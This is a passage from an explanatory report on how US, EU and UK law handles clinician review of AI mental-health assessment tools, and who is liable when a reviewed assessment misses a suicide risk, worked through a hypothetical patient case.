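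Suppose a psychologist's clinic in Chicago asks new clients to talk to a chatbot, which gathers their symptoms and suggests a likely disorder. The Act defines therapeutic communication as an interaction in a clinical or professional setting that is "intended to diagnose, treat, or address" someone's mental-health concerns. Its examples include direct interactions to understand a client's thoughts, emotions or experiences, which is a fair description of an intake interview. So the second ban seems to apply, even if the clinic argues that its chatbot only collects information and the psychologist makes the diagnosis. It would still apply if the psychologist read every transcript and interviewed every client afterwards. The fourth ban may apply too, because estimating whether someone is depressed looks a lot like detecting a mental state, although the Act doesn't define "detect".

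On this reading, the way NHS Talking Therapies patients use Limbic Access would be illegal in Illinois, even though a clinician interviews each of them. A PHQ-9 form on a tablet is probably legal, since software that only adds up nine answers hardly counts as AI. Software that drafts a note from an interview the psychologist conducted is also allowed. It is less clear whether a model may read the psychologist's own notes and suggest a diagnosis. The third ban covers recommendations and treatment plans but doesn't mention diagnoses, so the psychologist's approval might be enough, unless a court thought the model was detecting a mental state. A court or the state's regulator could also read the whole Act more narrowly.

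If a professional uses AI support in a recorded or transcribed session, they must first tell the client in writing that they will use AI and for what purpose, and the client must agree in writing. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as agreement, and the client can withdraw consent later. The consent rule doesn't lift the ban on therapeutic communication, so the clinic can't use a chatbot for this even if a client would rather type to one than talk to a stranger.

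The Act's list of licensed professionals includes psychologists, social workers, counsellors and advanced practice psychiatric nurses, but it excludes physicians. The four bans therefore don't bind a psychiatrist directly, and a psychiatrist's signature on an AI treatment plan wouldn't count as the approval that the third ban requires. A separate provision forbids any person or company to offer therapy services, which include diagnosis, to the public unless a licensed professional conducts them. Read literally, that provision would stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy, which the Illinois General Assembly can't have intended. A clinic run by psychiatrists would still be unwise to assume that its chatbot is exempt from the Act.

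The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act doesn't specify whether each conversation is a separate violation. If it is, a clinic could face up to $1 million in penalties for 100 conversations, enough to deter most small practices.

Illinois exempts self-help materials that are open to the public and don't claim to offer therapy. It is unclear whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as self-help material. If it does, people in Illinois would be allowed to describe their symptoms to ChatGPT with no clinician involved, but not to a clinic's tool, even if a psychologist checked every result. That would be strange, since the law is meant to protect people from unqualified providers.

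### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 903 had the same title as the Illinois Act and was at first much like it. According to the official digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026), early versions barred professionals from letting AI detect mental states. Later amendments allowed this and several other uses if a licensed professional reviewed and approved them.

The final text of *SB 903* (GovBuddy, 2026) would have required a licensed professional to review and approve any assessment results, diagnoses or treatment plans generated by AI. It would have required the same for "triage or screening", which the bill defined as assessing someone's symptoms to determine how urgently they need psychotherapy, and what kind or level they need. These requirements would have applied to companies and other organisations as well as individual clinicians.

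The bill exempted software that gives someone a standard questionnaire, scores it by the standard rules and passes the result to a licensed professional. The man in the Talking Therapies example scored 14 for depression and 12 for anxiety. A tool that only reported those scores would have needed no approval. If it had used them to rank depression above social anxiety, then chosen an extra questionnaire based on that ranking, it would have been assessing his condition and would probably have lost the exemption.

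Covering triage would have given professionals a chance to catch missed cases, because they would also have had to approve a tool's decision that someone did not need help. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, they would have had to review the 820 negative results as well as the 180 positive ones.

The bill was much vaguer about what approval involves. It did not require the professional to read the transcript, and it set no deadline. A clinician can approve a diagnosis after the software produces it and before anyone acts on it, but it is hard to see what they could approve in advance in a live conversation, short of checking each question before the software asks it. The bill exempted conversations with tools that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved or cleared for that use and that complied with federal health-privacy law.

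The rules were also unclear about emergencies. AI didn't need approval to advise someone who expressed serious mental-health concerns to talk to a licensed professional. That exemption didn't clearly cover software that inferred danger from a questionnaire score and directed the user to emergency services. A regulator would have been unlikely to punish a service for sending that message, but a cautious service might have disabled it.

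The bill's long list of acceptable reviewers included psychiatrists, unlike the Illinois Act's, as well as supervised trainees and social work interns. This would have made it easier to find reviewers. But a clinic could have given the approvals to its least experienced people, and in the mammogram experiment inexperienced readers were most easily misled by wrong suggestions. The bill would have protected professionals from discipline under its rules if a violation came solely from features outside their control in a tool their employer required them to use. The employer would have been responsible for deploying the tool lawfully.

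Three associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers sponsored SB 903, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The board, which licenses many of the state's therapists, supported the July version on condition that it be amended further. The California Hospital Association opposed an earlier version unless the legislature amended it, according to the association's *2026 Senate Appropriations Committee Suspense File Outcomes* (2026).

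LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records final votes of 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, followed by the governor's veto on 30 September 2026. The record gives no reasons, so the veto is not evidence that the governor objected to clinical review.

A milder rule remains in force in California. Clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must add a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message.

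*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois alongside Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont and Nevada. A state can have such a ban without requiring human review of AI assessments, or the reverse. The Illinois Act covers assessment tools because its definitions of therapy services and therapeutic communication include diagnosis. A law that only stopped companies from advertising a chatbot as a therapist would not affect most intake tools. A service that operates in several states therefore has to check each statute's definitions.

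### Advice to the FDA

The FDA regulates products, not clinical practice. Software intended to diagnose a psychiatric condition is a medical device under US law, but most mental-health apps are sold as wellness products that the agency has never reviewed. Federal law excludes from the definition of a device some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and aren't meant to rely mainly on them. An assessment tool that interviews patients itself does more than advise a professional, so it would probably not qualify for this exclusion.

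On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI devices for mental health. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none that used generative AI for a mental-health condition, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical product that the committee discussed, a therapy chatbot that a clinician prescribes to an adult with major depression who has refused ordinary therapy. The FDA then asked what would change if the maker sold the chatbot without a prescription, if the chatbot also diagnosed depression with no clinician involved, and if it diagnosed and treated several conditions related to sadness. Only the last two versions included assessment.

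For the prescription version, the committee wanted a clinician to evaluate the patient thoroughly first and look for causes such as substance use or metabolic illness. This demands more of the clinician than approving the software's conclusions. Members also wanted developers to test such devices in stages, beginning with clinician oversight, and to measure how often the devices missed safety problems.

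According to the FDA minutes, members considered autonomous diagnosis much riskier. A correct diagnosis requires ruling out other illnesses, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, and they thought current AI could not do these things reliably. Before anyone used such a device, they would want to see close agreement with clinicians, extensive randomised trials, and a way for the software to stop or bring in a human when a result was uncertain. They rated diagnosis across several conditions as the riskiest.

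According to the FDA summary, the committee also discussed whether trials should have to show that an autonomous device does as well as one with human involvement. That comparison would be very useful because it would measure what the human adds. Google's g-AMIE trial came close to it by comparing diagnoses before and after a doctor's edits. Close agreement with clinicians is a less reliable standard, because clinicians in the DSM-5 field trials agreed little with one another about depression.

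None of this is binding. The FDA's background paper, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and the committee only gives advice. The committee's opinion of what AI can't do dates from late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The call for trials is less dated, because stronger models can be tested in the same way.

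At the meeting, a committee member, Dr Liran, asked how to stop companies from meeting a human-in-the-loop rule with too few humans, a problem that neither Illinois nor California addressed. Chase Chick's company, Gray Sky AI, sells an app in which a licensed counsellor steps in when a conversation raises concerns. He answered that regulations should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users, and he thought licence holders should be held responsible when they can't keep up.

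A clinician who spends 150 hours a month on approvals can review 1,800 assessments at five minutes each, or 18,000 at 30 seconds each. Either pace could count as "review and approval" under SB 903's wording.

### Europe, the UK and professional bodies

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An assessment tool would generally be high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess before sale. Software that informs diagnosis usually needs this outside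 assessment.

A service could meet these duties by reviewing only selected assessments, if its staff had the power to intervene. The duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for such products, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until August 2028.

UK medical device rules focus on the product, and a device's class depends largely on what its manufacturer intends it to do. An outside body must assess a Class IIa device such as Limbic Access before it goes on sale, whereas the manufacturer of an ordinary Class I device can declare that the device meets the rules. The rules for neither class impose a general duty on clinicians to read the tool's reports. In Talking Therapies, the programme's own manual imposes that duty, so it would not bind a private company selling the same software to the public.

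The American Psychological Association's 2025 ethical guidance on AI leaves psychologists responsible for final decisions and warns them not to rely on the software blindly. It covers psychologists' professional conduct and creates no approval procedure for services. Vaile Wright, who spoke for the association at the FDA meeting, said that tools such as AI scribes may evolve towards diagnostic roles. Software that a psychologist adopted for note-taking could then begin to offer diagnoses, with no obvious moment for the psychologist to reconsider how closely to check it.

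| Rule | Who must review | What they review | When | Power to overrule the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | The licensed professional (not a physician) | AI recommendations and treatment plans | Not stated, but presumably before use | Can refuse approval |
| California's SB 903 (vetoed) | A licensed professional, including supervised trainees | Assessment results, diagnoses, treatment plans, triage | Not stated, but presumably before use | Can refuse approval |
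| EU AI Act (not yet applied to medical devices) | Trained people whom the service appoints | How the system works in use | While the system is in use | Can disregard or reverse a result, or stop the system |
| NHS Talking Therapies manual | A clinician | The patient, in a full assessment | Before assigning a problem descriptor | Makes the decision independently of the tool |

The requirement in the last row protects users most, because the clinician has to gather evidence from the patient. Under either American text, a reviewer could reject a diagnosis but would not have to ask the user anything.

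### Whether the law should require review

Much of the case for mandatory review rests on licensing. A user can complain to the board that licensed the reviewer, and the reviewer could lose the licence. A legal duty also stops companies from dropping their reviewers to gain a cost advantage over firms that pay for careful checks. Members of the FDA's committee also worried that people in underserved areas would get chatbots while everyone else got clinicians. A rule that applied to every service would at least forbid this.

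But requiring clinicians to approve AI assessments doesn't increase the number of clinicians. In a press release, Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, the bill's author acknowledged that nearly a third of Californians live where there are too few mental-health providers. If every assessment there needed approval, people would have to wait or go without, and some would turn to a general-purpose chatbot. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) lists overreliance on "AI therapists" with no clinical oversight among the concerns behind the bill. A strict rule for clinics could increase that overreliance if it left unsupervised alternatives easier to reach.

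Mandatory review can also remain in force after the reasons for it are gone. The Illinois Act has no procedure for exempting a tool, however accurate it becomes. SB 903 offered one through the FDA for conversations, but not clearly for diagnoses. A legislature could instead require review until independent trials showed that a tool did as well without it, and let a regulator decide when a tool had met that test.

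A legal duty to have a clinician review results is most justified when a result will put a diagnosis on someone's record or deny them care. Those decisions can usually wait a day for a clinician, but an urgent warning can't, so a good law would explicitly exempt urgent warnings. The law would also need to cover negative results. The Illinois approach seems worse than either SB 903 or the Talking Therapies manual, because it prohibits software from interviewing someone even when a clinician will interview them again.

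Any such duty would need enforcement, since services in some areas of England skipped the interview that the Talking Therapies manual already requires. A regulator could ask services to record how long each approval took and how often reviewers changed the result, which would make it easy to spot a clinician who approved 18,000 assessments in a month.

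## Who is responsible when a reviewed assessment is wrong

A service can follow every rule on review and still approve a wrong assessment. Suppose Ruth, who lives in an EU country, asks a private clinic for help with low mood. The clinic's AI assessment tool asks about her sleep and work, then whether she has thoughts of death. She answers "no more than anyone". Later, the tool asks who supports her. She writes that her sister has agreed to take the dog at the end of the month, "so that's everything sorted". The tool moves on to a question about alcohol without asking what she means.

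The tool's report rates Ruth's risk as low. The summary mentions poor sleep, trouble at work and a supportive sister, but leaves out the dog. A psychologist at the clinic, who has four minutes for each report, approves it and puts her on a six-week waiting list. Eight days later Ruth tries to kill herself. She survives with permanent injuries.

| | What they knew | What they controlled | What they could have done |
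|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the tool handled indirect hints in tests, if it ran any | The questions, the risk rating and the summary | Made the tool ask a follow-up question, or list remarks that the summary left out |
| Service (the clinic) | How many reports each psychologist had to approve | The four minutes, the waiting list and who receives alerts | Allowed more time, or tried the tool on hints like Ruth's before using it |
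| Treating clinician (the psychologist) | What the report contained, and that a transcript existed | Whether to approve | Opened the transcript, refused to approve, or phoned Ruth |
| User (Ruth) | What she meant | What she typed | Put it more plainly, if she had been well enough |

The psychologist had limited control. Even a short transcript takes about five minutes to read, so he couldn't have finished hers in four minutes, even if he had skipped the report. He could have found the remark about the dog only by luck or by falling behind.

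### Acting, explaining and paying

The question of who was responsible for Ruth's injuries could mean who should have acted on a warning, who must explain the error and correct the tool, or who should compensate her. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas and colleagues, 2026), a European analysis by specialists in psychiatry and bioethics, draws a similar distinction. It uses "responsibility" for people's duties and their part in causing harm, "accountability" for how they must explain and answer for those duties, and "liability" for the legal consequences.

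One named person should be responsible for acting on a warning at any given time. If an alert goes to a shared inbox, everyone who sees it can assume that somebody else has phoned the person at risk. Hipgrave, Goldie and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing risks and benefits*, interviewed 23 mental-health clinicians, most of them Australian, and showed them a video of a chatbot assessing and counselling a fictional immigrant. One clinician, recalling that the immigrant had mentioned feeling suicidal, asked, "who gets flagged to follow up on that?"

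Ruth's clinic had an answer to that question, because its alerts went to a duty nurse. But the tool had rated Ruth low risk, so the nurse never received an alert.

Explaining the error takes both the clinic and the developer. The psychologist can describe what he saw and why he approved the assessment, but not why the software left out the remark or whether it does the same to other users. The developer can investigate that and change the software for every clinic, but it may never hear about Ruth's case unless her clinic reports it. This work shouldn't wait for a court to decide who pays, because other people are still using the tool.

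### Suing for carelessness

In law, negligence is carelessness that harms someone. The details vary by country, but the injured person usually has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent person in that position, and so caused the harm.

The psychologist owed Ruth a duty of care once he was deciding what should happen to her. It is harder to say whether he fell below the standard of care, because a court would compare him with other competent psychologists, and the profession has no settled practice for approving AI reports. Madeira and colleagues propose a standard called "justified integration". It would require clinicians to know what the tool is for and where it is weak, consider whether the patient resembles the people the developer tested it on, and check the result against the patient's history, their own examination and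 what relatives or others report. In high-stakes decisions, clinicians would also record why they followed or overrode the tool's result.

The psychologist had never met Ruth and could check the result only against her transcript. Under this standard, it is hard to see how anyone could approve a low suicide-risk rating from a summary alone. He would have had to talk to her or leave the rating open until somebody did.

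Ruth would also have to show that a proper review would probably have prevented her injuries. If the psychologist had phoned that afternoon, she might have told him she was fine. He might also argue that she caused the injuries herself. That argument deserves little weight, because the purpose of assessing suicide risk is to prevent suicide attempts.

Her case against the clinic looks stronger. Madeira and colleagues distinguish a clinician's malpractice from organisational negligence, which covers how an organisation chooses a tool, tests it on its own patients, trains staff, fits the tool into their work and deals with alerts. In their example, a hospital requires staff to use an opaque suicide-risk tool without testing it locally, and they conclude that the psychiatrist's judgement is unlikely to be the main failure. Here, the clinic's managers set the four-minute limit. In many countries,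 the clinic would also have to pay for the psychologist's own negligence if it employed him, though this wouldn't protect his licence. A freelance reviewer might not have that cover.

The developer may have been negligent too, for instance if it never tested the tool on indirect hints, but the company holds the evidence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people in Ruth's position. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a breach of duty caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it did not expect an agreement, so negligence is still governed by each country's own law.

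*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the European Parliament argued about the withdrawal in October 2026. Socialist and Green members wanted new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. The Act is mostly about preventing harm, however. A breach of it might help Ruth prove her case, but the Act itself gives her no claim to compensation.

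### Suing over a defective product

Under product liability, Ruth would have to prove that the tool was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) rewrites these rules and explicitly counts software as a product, even when a company supplies it free of charge. The damage it covers includes death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health".

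A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people will foreseeably use the product and the specific needs of its intended users. If the whole purpose of a product is to prevent damage, they must also consider whether it failed to do so. Ruth could argue that preventing damage is the whole purpose of a tool that rates suicide risk, and that suicidal people often speak indirectly. The developer could answer that clinicians miss warnings too, as they did at Johns Hopkins. The result would probably depend on how often the tool misses remarks like hers and what the developer had promised.

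Under the directive, once Ruth has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as its test results. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the tool was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and Ruth can show that the defect or link is likely. The developer may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

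A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would be weak here, since Shi and colleagues have already described a model that moved on after a worrying answer.

Human review may make the tool safer, but the psychologist's approval doesn't reduce what the developer owes Ruth. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the damage. Ruth could therefore recover all her losses from the developer, which might then seek a share from the clinic under national law. The developer also can't limit its liability to her through its terms of use.

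The clinic could also count as a manufacturer. The directive's definition includes organisations that build a product for their own use and those that present themselves as its maker by putting their name on it, which could include a clinic that sells the chatbot to patients under its own brand. A clinic may also count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the tool outside the developer's control and then puts it to use. Raising the threshold for crisis alerts to reduce the duty nurse's workload might qualify as a substantial modification if it created a danger that the developer hadn't foreseen in its original risk assessment. The company that supplied the underlying language model could also be liable if a defect in the model made the tool defective.

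The new directive applies only to products that companies place on the EU market or first put into service after 8 December 2026. If the tool went on sale in 2025, the 1985 directive still applies, and its definition of a product doesn't mention software. It is less clear which directive applies if the developer launched the tool in 2025 and replaced its language model in 2027.

Each country also has to pass its own law to carry out the directive. Germany's parliament did so in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the law's supporters. Nicolas (2026) reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German law would cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Januschewsky (2026) pointed out in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December. People generally can't enforce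 a directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian in Ruth's position might have to rely on the older law for a while. The directive doesn't bind the UK, where the Talking Therapies tools are used.

### Whether the clinician becomes the place where blame lands

Product liability law may let Ruth claim from the developer, but the psychologist is much easier to find. His name is on the approval, and the system may have recorded that he spent three minutes and forty seconds on it. Many employees, over many months, probably made the decisions that led the software to omit the remark.

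The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence* (2024), by Lawton and colleagues, applied a similar idea to medicine and warned that clinicians could bear the legal consequences of AI advice they had no good way to check.

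Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about AI scribes in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*. Lawton and Habli worked on both papers, so the two are not independent. Preston and colleagues argue that a clinician's formal responsibility for a note is not evidence that the clinician can control its errors. Omissions are hard to spot, they write, and clinicians are under pressure from services that buy scribes to save time. A clinician who checks notes thoroughly may seem to be wasting the time the service paid to save.

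Unlike Ruth's psychologist, a doctor with an AI scribe was in the room and may remember what the patient said. But the psychologist could open Ruth's exact words with one click, while the doctor may have only a memory of several similar appointments. With 15 minutes instead of four, the psychologist might have been better placed than the doctor to catch an error.

Preston and colleagues cite research from several industries suggesting that neither training nor accountability does much to reduce automation bias. This challenges an argument often made for personal responsibility, that it makes clinicians careful. Their article is a commentary with no experiment of its own, so it can't show how often clinicians miss errors in practice. But if they are right, blaming the psychologist will do little to protect the next user who only hints at a problem.

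Holding reviewers legally liable for errors might do harm. Madeira and colleagues cite a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practising defensively because they feared legal trouble. A psychologist who has watched a colleague lose a lawsuit might send every slightly worrying user to the emergency department. Some of those users would spend a night there unnecessarily, and might be less frank the next time they were assessed.

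### The case for a named professional

The opposing view is that a patient needs one identifiable person with a duty to look after them. Only the psychologist could have both read Ruth's words and phoned her that afternoon. A licensing board can question him, and he has a professional reason to refuse work he considers unsafe. If the developer, clinic and model supplier each had part of the responsibility and nobody had all of it, they could spend years blaming one another while Ruth waited for an answer.

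Illinois keeps the licensed professional fully responsible for what AI produces. An Italian law of 2025 treats AI in health care as an aid and holds humans responsible for clinical decisions. Madeira and colleagues see this as a safeguard against giving software clinical authority, but warn that it could leave clinicians with too much of the burden unless they can recover money from those who made or deployed a bad system.

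They discuss three simpler ways to divide liability, which would have very different results for Ruth:

- If the law protected clinicians who reasonably relied on an approved tool, the psychologist might owe her nothing. But other clinicians would learn that agreeing with the software is the safe choice.
- If the law treated the tool as just another instrument, he would be fully liable. The developer and the clinic could then leave him to deal with the risks they had created.
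- If a public fund or insurance scheme compensated her without asking who was at fault, she would probably get her money soonest. Nobody would have much reason to improve the tool unless a regulator stepped in.

Madeira and colleagues prefer "layered accountability", in which each party answers for what it controlled and could have prevented. They present it as a proposal, and no European court has to follow it. The principle is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much each party owes when several could have prevented the same injury, as in Ruth's case.

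One way to divide responsibility is to compare what each party would have had to do to prevent the error. The developer could have changed the summary once for all users, and the clinic could have changed its schedule once for all staff. The psychologist, at four minutes per report, would have had to stay alert to a missing sentence in each of 105 reports over a seven-hour day. On these facts, the developer and the clinic should pay most of the compensation. The psychologist should still have to explain his decision, and he would deserve more of the blame if he had been free to take longer and chose not to.

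This also suggests that the two views are less opposed than they look. A named clinician can have a duty to act for the patient without being held responsible for everyone else's mistakes. But naming a clinician helps the patient only if that clinician can refuse a report, ask for more time and contact the user.

### How mock jurors judge clinicians

In American malpractice cases, a jury often decides whether a clinician was at fault. Two experiments have asked members of the public to act as jurors, though neither was about psychiatry.

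Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor received AI advice about drug treatment and the patient then came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more leniently than those who rejected it. When the AI had recommended something unusual, participants were not similarly lenient towards doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

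In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues had participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often if an AI had spotted the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. When both had missed it, they sided with the patient about as often as when the radiologist had used no AI. Ruth's psychologist therefore shouldn't expect to be excused because the tool agreed with him.

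Participants in such studies read a short description, hear no witnesses and usually don't discuss the case. In most of Europe, a judge would decide the case. Psychiatry may also differ from radiology, because a lawyer can't dispute what a brain bleed means but could argue that a remark about a dog was innocent. The remark will still look sinister to anyone who already knows what Ruth did next.

### If the psychologist had overruled a correct alert

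Suppose the tool had detected the remark and rated Ruth as high risk, and the psychologist had changed the rating to low. A court would then have to decide whether he had used good clinical judgement or carelessly ignored a warning.

The answer should depend on what the clinician did before overruling the alert. If he phoned Ruth and she told him convincingly that she was moving to a flat that doesn't allow pets, his decision was reasonable, even though it was wrong. If he overruled the alert only because most alerts are false, his decision would be much harder to defend. If one alert in 20 is right, a clinician who dismissed them all would be right 95% of the time but would miss everybody in danger. Twenty phone calls of ten minutes each take three hours and twenty minutes. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend reaching one person who may be about to die, but the clinic has to provide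 it.

In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, telling participants about the AI's error rates made them more lenient in some versions of the story. The psychologist's lawyer would therefore want the court to know about the 19 false alarms as well as the alert he got wrong. A product claim would usually fail because the tool gave the right warning, but it might succeed if the tool raised so many false alarms that the developer could foresee staff ignoring them.

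### If nobody had read the conversation

Suppose instead that the clinic used selective review, and Ruth's conversation wasn't in the sample. There would be no individual reviewer to blame, because no clinician approved the rating. Her claim against the developer would be unchanged. Her claim against the clinic would be about its decision to let a low-risk rating take effect without review.

A clinic that reads a random 10% of conversations has accepted that it will leave the rest unread, so missing one doesn't necessarily make it careless. It matters more whether the clinic should already have known about the fault. If the tool leaves out a serious hint in one of every 500 conversations and reviewers read 200 random ones a month, they have a 33% chance of seeing an example in the first month and a 91% chance within six. If reviewers had found three such omissions in the spring and the clinic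 had carried on as before, Ruth would have a strong case.

What the clinic had told her also matters. Someone who believes a psychologist will read every word may drop a hint, hoping he notices. If the clinic had told her that staff read only some conversations, she might have phoned instead.

### If Ruth had approved the summary

Finally, suppose the tool had shown Ruth its summary before sending it, and she had pressed "This looks right". Under the European Union's directive, courts may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. The developer would probably argue that she had a chance to correct the record and didn't take it.

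That argument should rarely succeed. Every sentence in the summary was true, and nobody had told Ruth that her remark about the dog was clinically important. She may also have been relieved that the tool hadn't picked it up. Even if she felt responsible for checking the summary, she was poorly placed to judge her own suicide risk. Courts must consider the specific needs of a product's intended users, so a summary page that relies on suicidal people to proofread it might even be evidence that the tool is defective.

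She would be more at fault if the summary had contained a factual error she could easily recognise, such as the wrong medication. Even then, a court would have to consider how ill she was when she read it.

### What to record

All these cases depend on facts that people will have forgotten by the time a court asks. A service and its developer could agree in their contract to keep the following records.

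| Record | Who keeps it | What it would settle in Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the software, the language model and its instructions | Developer | Whether the fault was new, and which other users it may have affected |
| The report exactly as it appeared on screen, and whether the reviewer opened the transcript | Service | What the psychologist saw |
| Time allowed for the review, as well as time spent | Service | Whether he rushed or the clinic rushed him |
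| Changes to the report, with a reason for following or overruling a risk rating | Treating clinician | How he reached his decision |
| Who received each alert, when they saw it and what they did | Service | Whether anyone had the job of acting |
| Earlier reports of similar errors | Developer and service | Whether they already knew |

The time allowed is the easiest of these to leave out, because software automatically records the time spent but not the time allowed. The psychologist looks careless if the log shows only that he took less than four minutes and never opened the transcript, but a schedule of 15 reports an hour, or four minutes each, suggests that the clinic was at fault.

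Keeping records also takes time. Madeira and colleagues warn against turning oversight into extra paperwork that nobody has time for, and suggest short templates, audits of a sample and a clear owner for each alert. The software can fill in most of the table automatically, so the clinician needs to write only the reason, and only for serious decisions.

The service and the developer also need to keep these records long enough for a possible claim. Under the directive, Ruth would have three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about her injury, the defect and whom to hold liable. In most cases, the right to sue ends ten years after the product went on the market. The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the developer still has, so a developer that deletes its logs after 12 months may have nothing to disclose. Contracts should therefore set a minimum retention period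 and strictly limit who can see the stored transcripts.

Lawsuits are a slow way to get software fixed, so the clinic should tell the developer about Ruth within days. The developer should then search for similar omissions elsewhere and warn other services without waiting to finish the repair. Near misses should be handled the same way. If another psychologist had noticed the missing remark and phoned Ruth in time, nobody would have sued, but the tool would have had the same fault. Staff are more likely to report such cases if the report can't be used to discipline them for an honest mistake.
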